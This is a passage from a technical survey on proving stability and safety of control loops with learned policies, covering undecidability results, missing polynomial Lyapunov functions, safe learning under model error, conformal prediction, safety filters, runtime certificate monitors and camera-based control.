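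Such a proof has to cover every starting state, including those that do not represent any sensible stage of a computation. To handle these states, the construction runs the program with a limit on the number of steps. Each time the program reaches the limit, the construction erases everything except the limit, raises it by at least one and restarts the program. If the program stops after T steps, at most T restarts can occur from any starting state, but if it never stops, the restarts continue forever. Each restart moves the state farther from the target, so the target is stable exactly when the program stops.

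*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) extends the result to asymptotic stability. It proves that, for every odd degree from three upwards, asymptotic stability is undecidable for homogeneous systems (those whose terms all have the same degree) with enough state variables. Both main theorems have computer-checked versions in the proof language Lean.

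A decidable question can still take too long to answer. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) shows that ten common questions are NP-hard, nine of them for polynomial systems. The questions include whether a ball lies in the region of attraction, whether trajectories that start near the target avoid an obstacle, and whether any stabilising policy exists.

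Checking whether the unit ball is invariant under polynomial dynamics is NP-hard. Let p be a polynomial whose terms all have degree four, and let the dynamics be ẋ = −∇p(x). The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −2x·∇p(x) = −8p(x). The unit ball is therefore invariant exactly when p is never negative, and checking this is a known NP-hard problem.

Invariance can be hard to check even when the dynamics are linear. If p is a homogeneous quartic polynomial, its value is multiplied by e^{4t} along each trajectory of ẋ = x, so the set p(x) ≤ 1 is invariant exactly when p is never positive. Ahmadi and colleagues mistakenly use ẋ = −x, under which the set is always invariant, but changing the sign repairs their proof.

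*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a system with a neural policy is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has a single neuron.

### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

A search for a polynomial Lyapunov function can also fail because none exists. One example is the system that passed through a state near 8,100 on its way to the target,

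ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

The function log(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves that the system is globally asymptotically stable, but no polynomial can. If a polynomial V did, V(x₁, a) would depend on x₁ for some a > 0. The trajectory from (k, ak) reaches (e^{a(k−1)}, a) after time log k, and V would have to be lower there than at the start. But V grows exponentially with k at the later point and only like a power of k at the start. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials works either.

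This obstacle involves only states far from the target. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Peet that locally exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. Without exponential stability, a polynomial Lyapunov function may not exist even close to the target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) shows this with a system of degree seven.

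Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler example of degree three with integer coefficients. In terms of the distance r and the angle θ, it is

ṙ = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), θ̇ = r².

The state circles the target. In each half-turn, its distance from the target grows 34-fold at one stage, but by the end it has shrunk to about 4% of its value at the start of the half-turn. The function r²e^{−5 sin 2θ} decreases along every trajectory.

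Suppose a homogeneous polynomial P of degree m were also a Lyapunov function. On the unit circle, let g(θ) be the derivative of log P with respect to θ, divided by m. For P not to increase, 1 − 5cos 2θ − g(θ) must never be negative. This expression averages 1, so its Fourier coefficient at frequency 2 is at most 1 in size. Since 5cos 2θ contributes 5/2, the coefficient of g must be at least 3/2 in size. But Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the coefficient of g is below 1 in size for every such polynomial, whatever its degree, so none can be a Lyapunov function. They then extend the argument to all functions with a power series at the target.

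Their system does have a rational Lyapunov function, which is a ratio of two polynomials. Every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has one, and for any given degree an algorithm can decide whether one of a suitable form exists. A program that tries one degree after another will therefore eventually confirm the stability of any stable system in this class, but it will run forever on an unstable one.

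If the necessary degree had a computable upper limit, the program could stop there and answer "unstable", which would make the question decidable. The theorem by Shevchenko and colleagues therefore implies that no computable limit exists. Korda draws the same conclusion about the size of sum-of-squares programs for linear systems with ReLU policies.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems rule out a single program that answers every instance exactly, but a proof may still exist for a particular policy. For example, suppose a two-counter program adds 1 to c₀ at line 0, jumps back to line 0 from line 1 if c₁ = 0, and stops at line 2. If the current line p and both counters start at 0, the program runs forever and c₀ grows without limit, so no finite simulation covers the whole trajectory. But the states with p equal to 0 or 1, c₁ = 0 and a whole number in c₀ form an invariant set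 that contains the starting state and excludes line 2. This proves that the program never reaches line 2 and is therefore safe for all time.

Stable policies may often be easy to prove stable. Korda generated random linear systems with ReLU networks, with up to 50 state variables or 500 neurons, and searched for quadratic Lyapunov functions that could also depend on the neurons' outputs. The search found one for every stable system and none for the unstable ones. However, Korda generated the stable systems by limiting the size of the matrices enough to guarantee stability, so they were probably easier to prove stable than trained policies.

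A designer can also limit which policies to consider, for example by training on verified bounds and discarding any policy without a proof. Löfberg points out that in model predictive control, suitable terminal costs and constraints guarantee stability by construction.

Safety over a finite horizon is decidable when the dynamics are simple. If the dynamics are linear, the policy is a ReLU network and the starting set is a polyhedron, the states reachable at each step form a finite union of polyhedra, which a program can compute exactly.

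Another option is to accept a numerical tolerance. Gao and colleagues consider programs that answer either "stable" or "unstable under perturbations of size δ", where the user chooses δ > 0. If both are true, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this question is decidable for a very wide range of nonlinear systems if time, states and distances all have fixed limits. Tolerance helps because the undecidable instances can depend on exact arithmetic. For example, a loop confined to the interval from −1 to 1 could store a counter c as 2⁻ᶜ, but at c = 50, adding 1 to the counter changes the state by less than 10⁻¹⁵.

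The time limit makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Lyapunov stability requires that, for every tolerance, all states starting close enough to the target stay within that tolerance. Over a finite time, even unstable loops usually satisfy this. Under the weak policy u = −sat(0.9x), the state grows by 10% per step, but it stays within a small tolerance ε for 100 steps if it starts within ε/14,000. Fixing both distances is more informative. For example, this policy does not keep every state that starts within 0.01 of the target within 0.1 of it for 100 steps, because a state that starts 0.01 away is more than 0.1 away by step 25.

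Without a time limit, the question remains undecidable even with a tolerance. Testing longer and longer periods may reveal an instability, but it can never confirm stability.

### What a failed search shows

A failed search for a certificate does not show that a loop is unstable or unsafe. The program may have stopped too early, or the family of functions that it searched may contain no certificate. For example, the loop

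x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

is stable because both eigenvalues are 0.5, but no multiple of x₁² + x₂² is a Lyapunov function, since the state (0, 1) moves to (10, 0.5). The function x₁² + 1,000x₂² works. Gao and colleagues describe a test that can show that no function in a given family satisfies the Lyapunov conditions robustly, but this result says nothing about other families.

A trajectory that reaches an unsafe state disproves safety, and an exact cycle away from the target disproves convergence. In the running example with the policy u = −sat(3.2x), the state 1/3 moves to −1/3 and then back to 1/3, so a trajectory that starts at 1/3 never converges.

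An unstable linear approximation proves that the target itself is unstable. With the same policy, the loop near the target is x⁺ = −1.2x, so the distance from the target grows by 20% per step. This test is inconclusive for the homogeneous systems of degree three or more used in the undecidability proofs, because their linear approximation is zero.

A search for counterexamples can also run forever. For each kind of claim, the table shows whether some program can eventually confirm every true claim, and whether some program can eventually refute every false one.

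| Claim | Confirms every true claim | Refutes every false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety for N steps, linear dynamics and ReLU policy | yes | yes |
| Safety for all time, linear dynamics and ReLU policy | no | yes |
| Global asymptotic stability, homogeneous polynomial dynamics | yes | no |
| Lyapunov stability, homogeneous polynomial dynamics | probably not | no |

To check whether a control loop stays safe over unlimited time, a designer can search for an invariant set that proves safety and, in parallel, for a violation. Either search may settle the question, but for some safe loops both will run forever.

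## Evidence when the true dynamics are unknown

Every proof in the preceding sections concerns a model. If the real motor is weaker or the real floor more slippery than in the model, a property proved for the model can fail to hold for the machine. Extending the proof to the machine requires a bound on the difference between the machine and the model.

### Model error as a disturbance

Write the real dynamics as

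x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + e(x, u),

where f̂ is the model and e is its error. If |e| never exceeds w̄, a proof that covers all disturbances up to w̄ also covers the real system. In the running example, the provably safe set therefore shrinks to [−(1 − w̄), 1 − w̄], as it did for disturbances, and disappears for w̄ above 0.5.

Suppose the real system multiplies the state by 2.1 at each step instead of 2. For states between −1 and 1, the model's error, 0.1x, is at most 0.1 in size, so [−0.9, 0.9] is safe for the real system too. The actual limit is about 0.909, where full force just holds the state in place.

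For barrier functions in continuous time, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, put the error bound r into the condition itself:

∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + ah(x) ≥ r|∇h(x)|.

The error can lower the rate of change of h by at most r|∇h(x)|, so the ordinary condition holds for the real system. The error only has to stay below r along the trajectories that the loop follows, but those trajectories, and therefore the error along them, depend on the policy.

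Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a simple model's error by comparing it with a detailed simulator. They run the simulator many times for each of a set of state-action pairs, average the next states, and fit a function that exceeds the gap between this average and the model's prediction. They use a Lipschitz constant to extend the bound to the states in between. An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's randomness, and a controller designed with it hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot from the same starting point.

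The new proof limits the chance of a sampling error at each state-action pair separately, but the fitted function depends on all the pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a 0.1% chance of error at each, the union bound guarantees nothing, so the method needs many more simulator runs per pair than the theorem states. The guarantee also covers only the simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality.

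### Learning the dynamics without leaving the safe region

A learner can also reduce the model error while the system runs. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this without losing stability. Many of their assumptions reappear in later methods.

They model the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a function. For every state and action it gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. The method assumes that

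- with probability at least 1 − δ, the real next state is within βσ of μ at every state and action, for a known β,
- the dynamics and the policy have known Lipschitz constants, and
- a starting policy stabilises the target from some small set of states.

If V is a Lyapunov function with Lipschitz constant L, its value at the next state is at most V(μ) + Lβσ. The program checks on a grid that this bound is below V(x), with a margin that covers the states between grid points. The largest sublevel set that passes is the certified region. The program then considers the state-action pairs that start in this region and whose next state is sure to lie in it, and selects the pair with the greatest model uncertainty. It takes a measurement there, updates the model and the policy, and repeats the check.

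The running example shows how the region grows, using exact bounds instead of statistical ones. Suppose the engineer knows that x⁺ = 2x + u + g(x), that g(0) = 0 and that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.5. The true g is zero everywhere. Before any measurement, g(x) could be as large as 0.5|x|, so under full force the next state could be 2.5x − 1. This is below x only for x < 2/3, so the certified region of u = −sat(1.8x) is |x| < 2/3.

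A measurement at 0.6 then shows that g(0.6) = 0. For larger x, g can be at most 0.5(x − 0.6), which extends the region to 0.867, and a measurement at −0.6 does the same on the other side. Each further pair of measurements near the edges of the region leaves about a third of the remaining distance to ±1. If the engineer could only bound the Lipschitz constant by 1.5, no action would be guaranteed to reduce |x| at any state, and the process could not begin.

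Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement drives the system out of it. In simulation, they gave the program a pendulum model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region for a policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen.

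The theoretical β made the program too cautious, so the researchers set it to 2 for the test, which gives an interval of two standard deviations. Such an interval contains a normally distributed value about 95% of the time at a single state, but the theorem needs the interval to hold at all states at once. The theorem therefore does not cover the clean run, which is experimental evidence.

### What later methods still assume

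The 2017 method needs a grid and, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a reset of the system at every time step. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) removed the resets in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their planner accepts a plan only if, under every dynamics model that fits the data, the system obeys the constraints and ends in a set already known to be safe. Among these plans, it chooses one that reaches a poorly understood state under at least one of those models. The learner then either takes a measurement at that state or, if the real system departs from the prediction, learns from the deviation.

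This kind of exploration cannot find every safe policy, because some are separated from the starting policy by unsafe ones, which a learner that never takes a risk cannot try.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces the computing time by using an approximation of the Gaussian process that still has an error bound. Its planner picks the trajectory with the largest total uncertainty among those that satisfy the safety constraints.

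Wendl and colleagues rely on a fallback policy, for example one trained in a simulator. At each step, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learned policy acts now and the fallback takes over afterwards. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback acts immediately. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, with a weight of

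C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/s,

where C bounds the cost and the kernel, n is the number of state variables and s is the standard deviation of the noise. For C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to the estimated cost of every step, so with a budget of 25 the fallback would act almost all the time.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such penalties by drawing many random dynamics from the Gaussian process and requiring the policy to be safe under all of them. With enough draws, one is probably close to the true dynamics. The number of draws their formula requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four state variables and a norm bound of B = 3, it is at least 200 million for 95% confidence. They found that far fewer draws worked in practice,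 so the evidence for using fewer comes from their experiments, which included real hardware.

| Method | What stays within limits during learning | Safe start that it needs | What it must know about the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | the state, inside the region of attraction | a policy that stabilises a small set | Lipschitz constants, β |
| Prajapat and colleagues | state and action at every step | an invariant set | norm bound B, Lipschitz constants, noise bound |
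| Wendl and colleagues | expected discounted cost | a fallback policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics | norm bound B, Lipschitz constants |
| Vignola and colleagues | expected cost of an episode | a policy that is safe with a margin under all plausible dynamics | norm bound B, smooth prior model |

The last two methods guarantee only an average, so individual violations can still occur. The norm bound B limits how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, and a valid β usually depends on B. No finite set of measurements can confirm B, because the dynamics could have a narrow spike between any two measured points.

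### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose the learner knows that the system is either x⁺ = 2x + u or x⁺ = 2x − u, but not which. From x = 0.9, the first system stays within the recoverable states only if u is at most −0.8, and the second only if u is at least 0.8. Any first action therefore makes failure inevitable in at least one system. From x = 0.4, however, the action u = 0.1 leads to 0.9 in the first system and 0.7 in the second. Both states are recoverable, and the learner can tell from the result which system it is controlling.

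The learner succeeds from 0.4 because it knows in advance that a small action there is safe and what it will learn from the outcome. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a general version of the negative result. If knowing the exact outcome of every known-safe action would not prove any other action safe, a safe learner can never leave the known-safe set. If every action in that set is worse than the best action by at least c, the learner loses at least c in every round.

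Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that a learner that knows a policy satisfying the constraint with a margin can avoid all violations with arbitrarily high probability, while its total loss of reward over K episodes grows roughly like √K. If such a policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, they guarantee only that the total violation stays bounded. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) argues that in many applications doing nothing is a known safe policy. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car, but not for a drone in flight or in the running example, where the state doubles if the controller does nothing.

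*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) seems to contradict these limits. It considers systems ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u in which f is completely unknown. It proves that no controller can guarantee safety from the present state alone, because at the boundary of the safe set f could overpower any action the controller picks and push the state out. But a controller that also has a record of the time just before, however short, can avoid every violation.

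The controller can infer the combined effect of f and its last action from the recent motion, so it only has to correct that action. Suppose the safe states are x < 1 and the system is ẋ = f(x) + bu, with b between 1 and 2. The state is near the boundary and moving outwards at 0.6, and the last action was −0.3. Lowering the action by 0.7 changes the velocity by between −0.7 and −1.4, so the state now moves inwards at 0.1 or more, whatever f is.

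The method therefore needs prior knowledge of g, but not of f. Its designer must know in which direction each action pushes the state and roughly how strongly. A learner that can't distinguish 2x + u from 2x − u lacks this knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the actions can push the state in every direction, which excludes the robot approaching a wall, because its motor directly changes its velocity but not its position. The actuators must also be strong enough to deliver the correction.

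A designer who does not know the true dynamics can still limit the number of violations. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a choice among machines, some of which sometimes cause damage. The learner discards a machine the first time it causes damage. If three machines cause damage in 50%, 10% and 1% of uses, the learner uses them 112 times on average (2 + 10 + 100) before discarding all three, but suffers damage only three times.

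Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, trained policies in simulation without starting from a stabilising policy. During training, their program estimated a linear model of the system near the target, computed the optimal linear controller for that model and trained the network to match the controller's slope there. They proved the finished policies stable with a separate verification tool, but nothing kept the system stable during training.

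### How much a clean test record proves

Tests on the real system can bound a policy's failure rate without a bound on the model error. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about p = 3/n. After n episodes without a failure, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At this confidence level, 3,000 such episodes show a rate below 0.1%, and showing a rate below one in a million requires 3 million. One failure in 3,000 episodes raises the bound to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

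*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) expresses the same result as a distribution. After N episodes with k failures, it describes the probability of a safe run with the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). The true probability is a fixed number, but the 5th percentile of this distribution is the standard exact 95% lower confidence bound on it.

The number of episodes needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so testing works where verifiers time out. But the result applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose that in the running example the test draws starts uniformly between −1.0005 and 1.0005. Only 0.05% of them lead to a violation, so 3,000 episodes have a 22% chance of containing none. If real starts lay between 1.0001 and 1.0005, every run would fail. The result also depends on episode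 length, because none of these failures happens before the tenth step and nine-step episodes would never show one.

The bound also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. If 20 candidate policies each fail in 0.1% of episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 episodes without a failure. An engineer who tests 20 candidates and keeps one that never failed needs about 6,000 failure-free episodes from it to support the same bound. If the tests ran in a simulator, the bound applies only to the policy's failure rate in that simulator.

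### Conformal prediction in a closed loop

Conformal prediction uses errors from past runs to bound the error on a new one. The engineer runs the system n times, gives each run a score, such as the largest model error along the trajectory, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, bounds the new run's score with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee relies on the new run being equally likely to have any rank among the 100.

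This requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs of one policy from the same distribution of starting states are exchangeable, but runs of two different policies generally are not. This creates a circular problem in control, because the designer measures the error bound r under one policy and uses r to design a new policy, which then visits other states, where the error may be larger.

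Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee fails even though the designer follows the procedure. The model is ẋ = u, the real system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, the safe states are x ≥ 0, and initial states are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the calibration policy u = −1, the state always grows, so every run is safe. Over one unit of time, the model error stays below r = 6.2 in 90% of runs. With a = 1, the robust barrier condition then requires u + x ≥ 6.2, so u is at least 5.2 while x is between 0 and 1. Such actions push the real system's state down, and every run becomes unsafe within 0.14 units of time.

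*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for a car and a pedestrian who reacts to how the car drives. The method changes the policy in small steps. The car starts with a cautious safety radius, say 2 metres, that is valid for its first policy. After each batch of runs, the program computes a new radius and adds the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the planned policy change could cause.

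This method needs a Lipschitz constant for the pedestrian's reactions, which nobody knows. It also needs at least 922 runs under each new policy to give any bound for a 5% failure probability and 99% confidence in the calibration.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe policy. It limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and uses past data to set the limit. Its guarantee holds on average, so a particular deployment can be riskier than promised, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same weakness. With 19 calibration runs and α = 5%, the bound is the largest score, which covers 95% of new runs on average, but 13.5% of calibration sets give a bound that covers fewer than 90%. *High Probability Risk Control* offers a guarantee for the individual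 deployment, but it holds only in the limit of large samples.

### Filters that correct the policy's actions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuator. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − π(x)|² over the admissible actions u that satisfy the barrier condition.

The filter applies the policy's action if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise applies the closest action that does. For dynamics of the form f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is linear in u, so with simple action limits, finding the closest action is a quadratic program that a computer can solve within one control interval.

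In the running example, let h(x) = 1 − |x| and require h to fall by at most half at each step. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2, so the next state can be at most 0.9. If a badly trained policy outputs 0, the filter changes this to −0.7. If the model error can be as large as 0.1, the designer uses h(x) = 0.9 − |x| and leaves a margin of 0.1 on the predicted next state, so the filter outputs −0.85.

The filter's safety guarantee requires a barrier function that is valid within the actuator's limits, a correct bound on the model error and an accurate measurement of the state. It does not depend on the learned policy. The filter does not provide stability. If the policy keeps outputting 0, the filtered state moves from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975. It stays safe but approaches the edge of the safe set instead of the target.

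A shield works similarly but hands control to a complete backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to decide when to intervene. The designer then has to verify only the backup policy, which can be as simple as a linear controller. The method still needs that backup policy in advance, along with an invariant set and smooth dynamics.

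### Checking and reusing certificates during operation

If a neural certificate is too large to verify before deployment, a monitor can check the part relevant to the current state while the system runs. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use the system's equations and the limits on its actions to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. The monitor then checks the barrier conditions on the linear pieces of the network where the edge of the certified set crosses this region. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

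A test of the monitor used a satellite approaching another satellite, a system with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Full verification of a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours, while the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. Full verification had shown that another certificate, with 16 layers, was invalid. The monitor found a fault in that certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead.

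The monitor postpones verification but still depends on the same assumptions. It predicts with a model, so an error in the model can make its predictions wrong. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a warning near the edge of the certified set may come too late. In the running example, a warning at x = 1.01 would be useless.

The dynamics may also change after certification, for instance when someone spills water on a warehouse floor. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show how much of a probabilistic guarantee survives if the change affects only a known set of states. The original certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale V, at most 1 at the start, that proves a success probability of p. If m is the lowest value of V among the affected states and is at least 1, the certificate still proves

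the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m.

The formula treats every affected state as a failure. By Ville's inequality, V rises from 1 to m with probability at most 1/m, so the system reaches the affected states with at most that probability. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the certificate V(x) = 4x² proved a success probability of at least 74%. If the dynamics change in an unknown way between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, the smallest value of V there is m = 4 × 0.8² = 2.56, and the guarantee falls to 61%.

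In the warehouse example, the guarantee for a robot's trip between two rooms fell from 88% to 70% after a neighbouring room became unsafe. Calculating the reduced guarantee takes about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. But someone has to know where the dynamics changed, and the guarantee is lost entirely if the change affects states where V is below 1.

### Policies that see only camera images

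A policy that works from camera images does not observe the state directly. If a network first estimates the state from the image, a designer can treat the estimation error like a model error. In the running example, suppose the estimate x̂ is off by at most ē and the policy applies u = −sat(1.8x̂). Near the target, the next state is 0.2x plus an error of up to 1.8ē, so the state settles within 2.25ē of the target. This works from every start between −1 and 1 as long as ē is below 4/9, because the policy still uses full force near ±1 despite an error of that size.

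A safety filter has to satisfy its condition at every state compatible with the image. If the estimate is 0.8 and the error is at most 0.05, the true state may be as high as 0.85, so the filter without model error has to apply −0.775 instead of −0.7.

Some images don't determine the state. A single image does not show velocity, so the network needs several frames. If a camera showed the distance from the target but not the side, the states 0.9 and −0.9 would look the same. Safety requires an action of at most −0.8 at 0.9 and at least 0.8 at −0.9, so no policy could be safe in both states.

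The harder task is to find a valid ē. A proof would need a model that gives the image for every state, including lighting, dirt and unexpected objects. Even with such a model, the network would be large by the standards of current verifiers. A 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image has 4,096 inputs, whereas the controllers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 12. Yang and colleagues could verify a quadrotor with lidar because a short formula gives the lidar readings for each state.

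Alternatively, one can measure the estimator's errors on test images and apply conformal prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite several works that do this and build the resulting error sets into barrier functions, but note that these methods require exchangeable data. Errors measured on daytime images are a poor guide to errors at night. A new policy can also change which images the camera records, for example by driving closer to obstacles, and the old error bound may then fail even if the camera, the network and the lighting stay the same.
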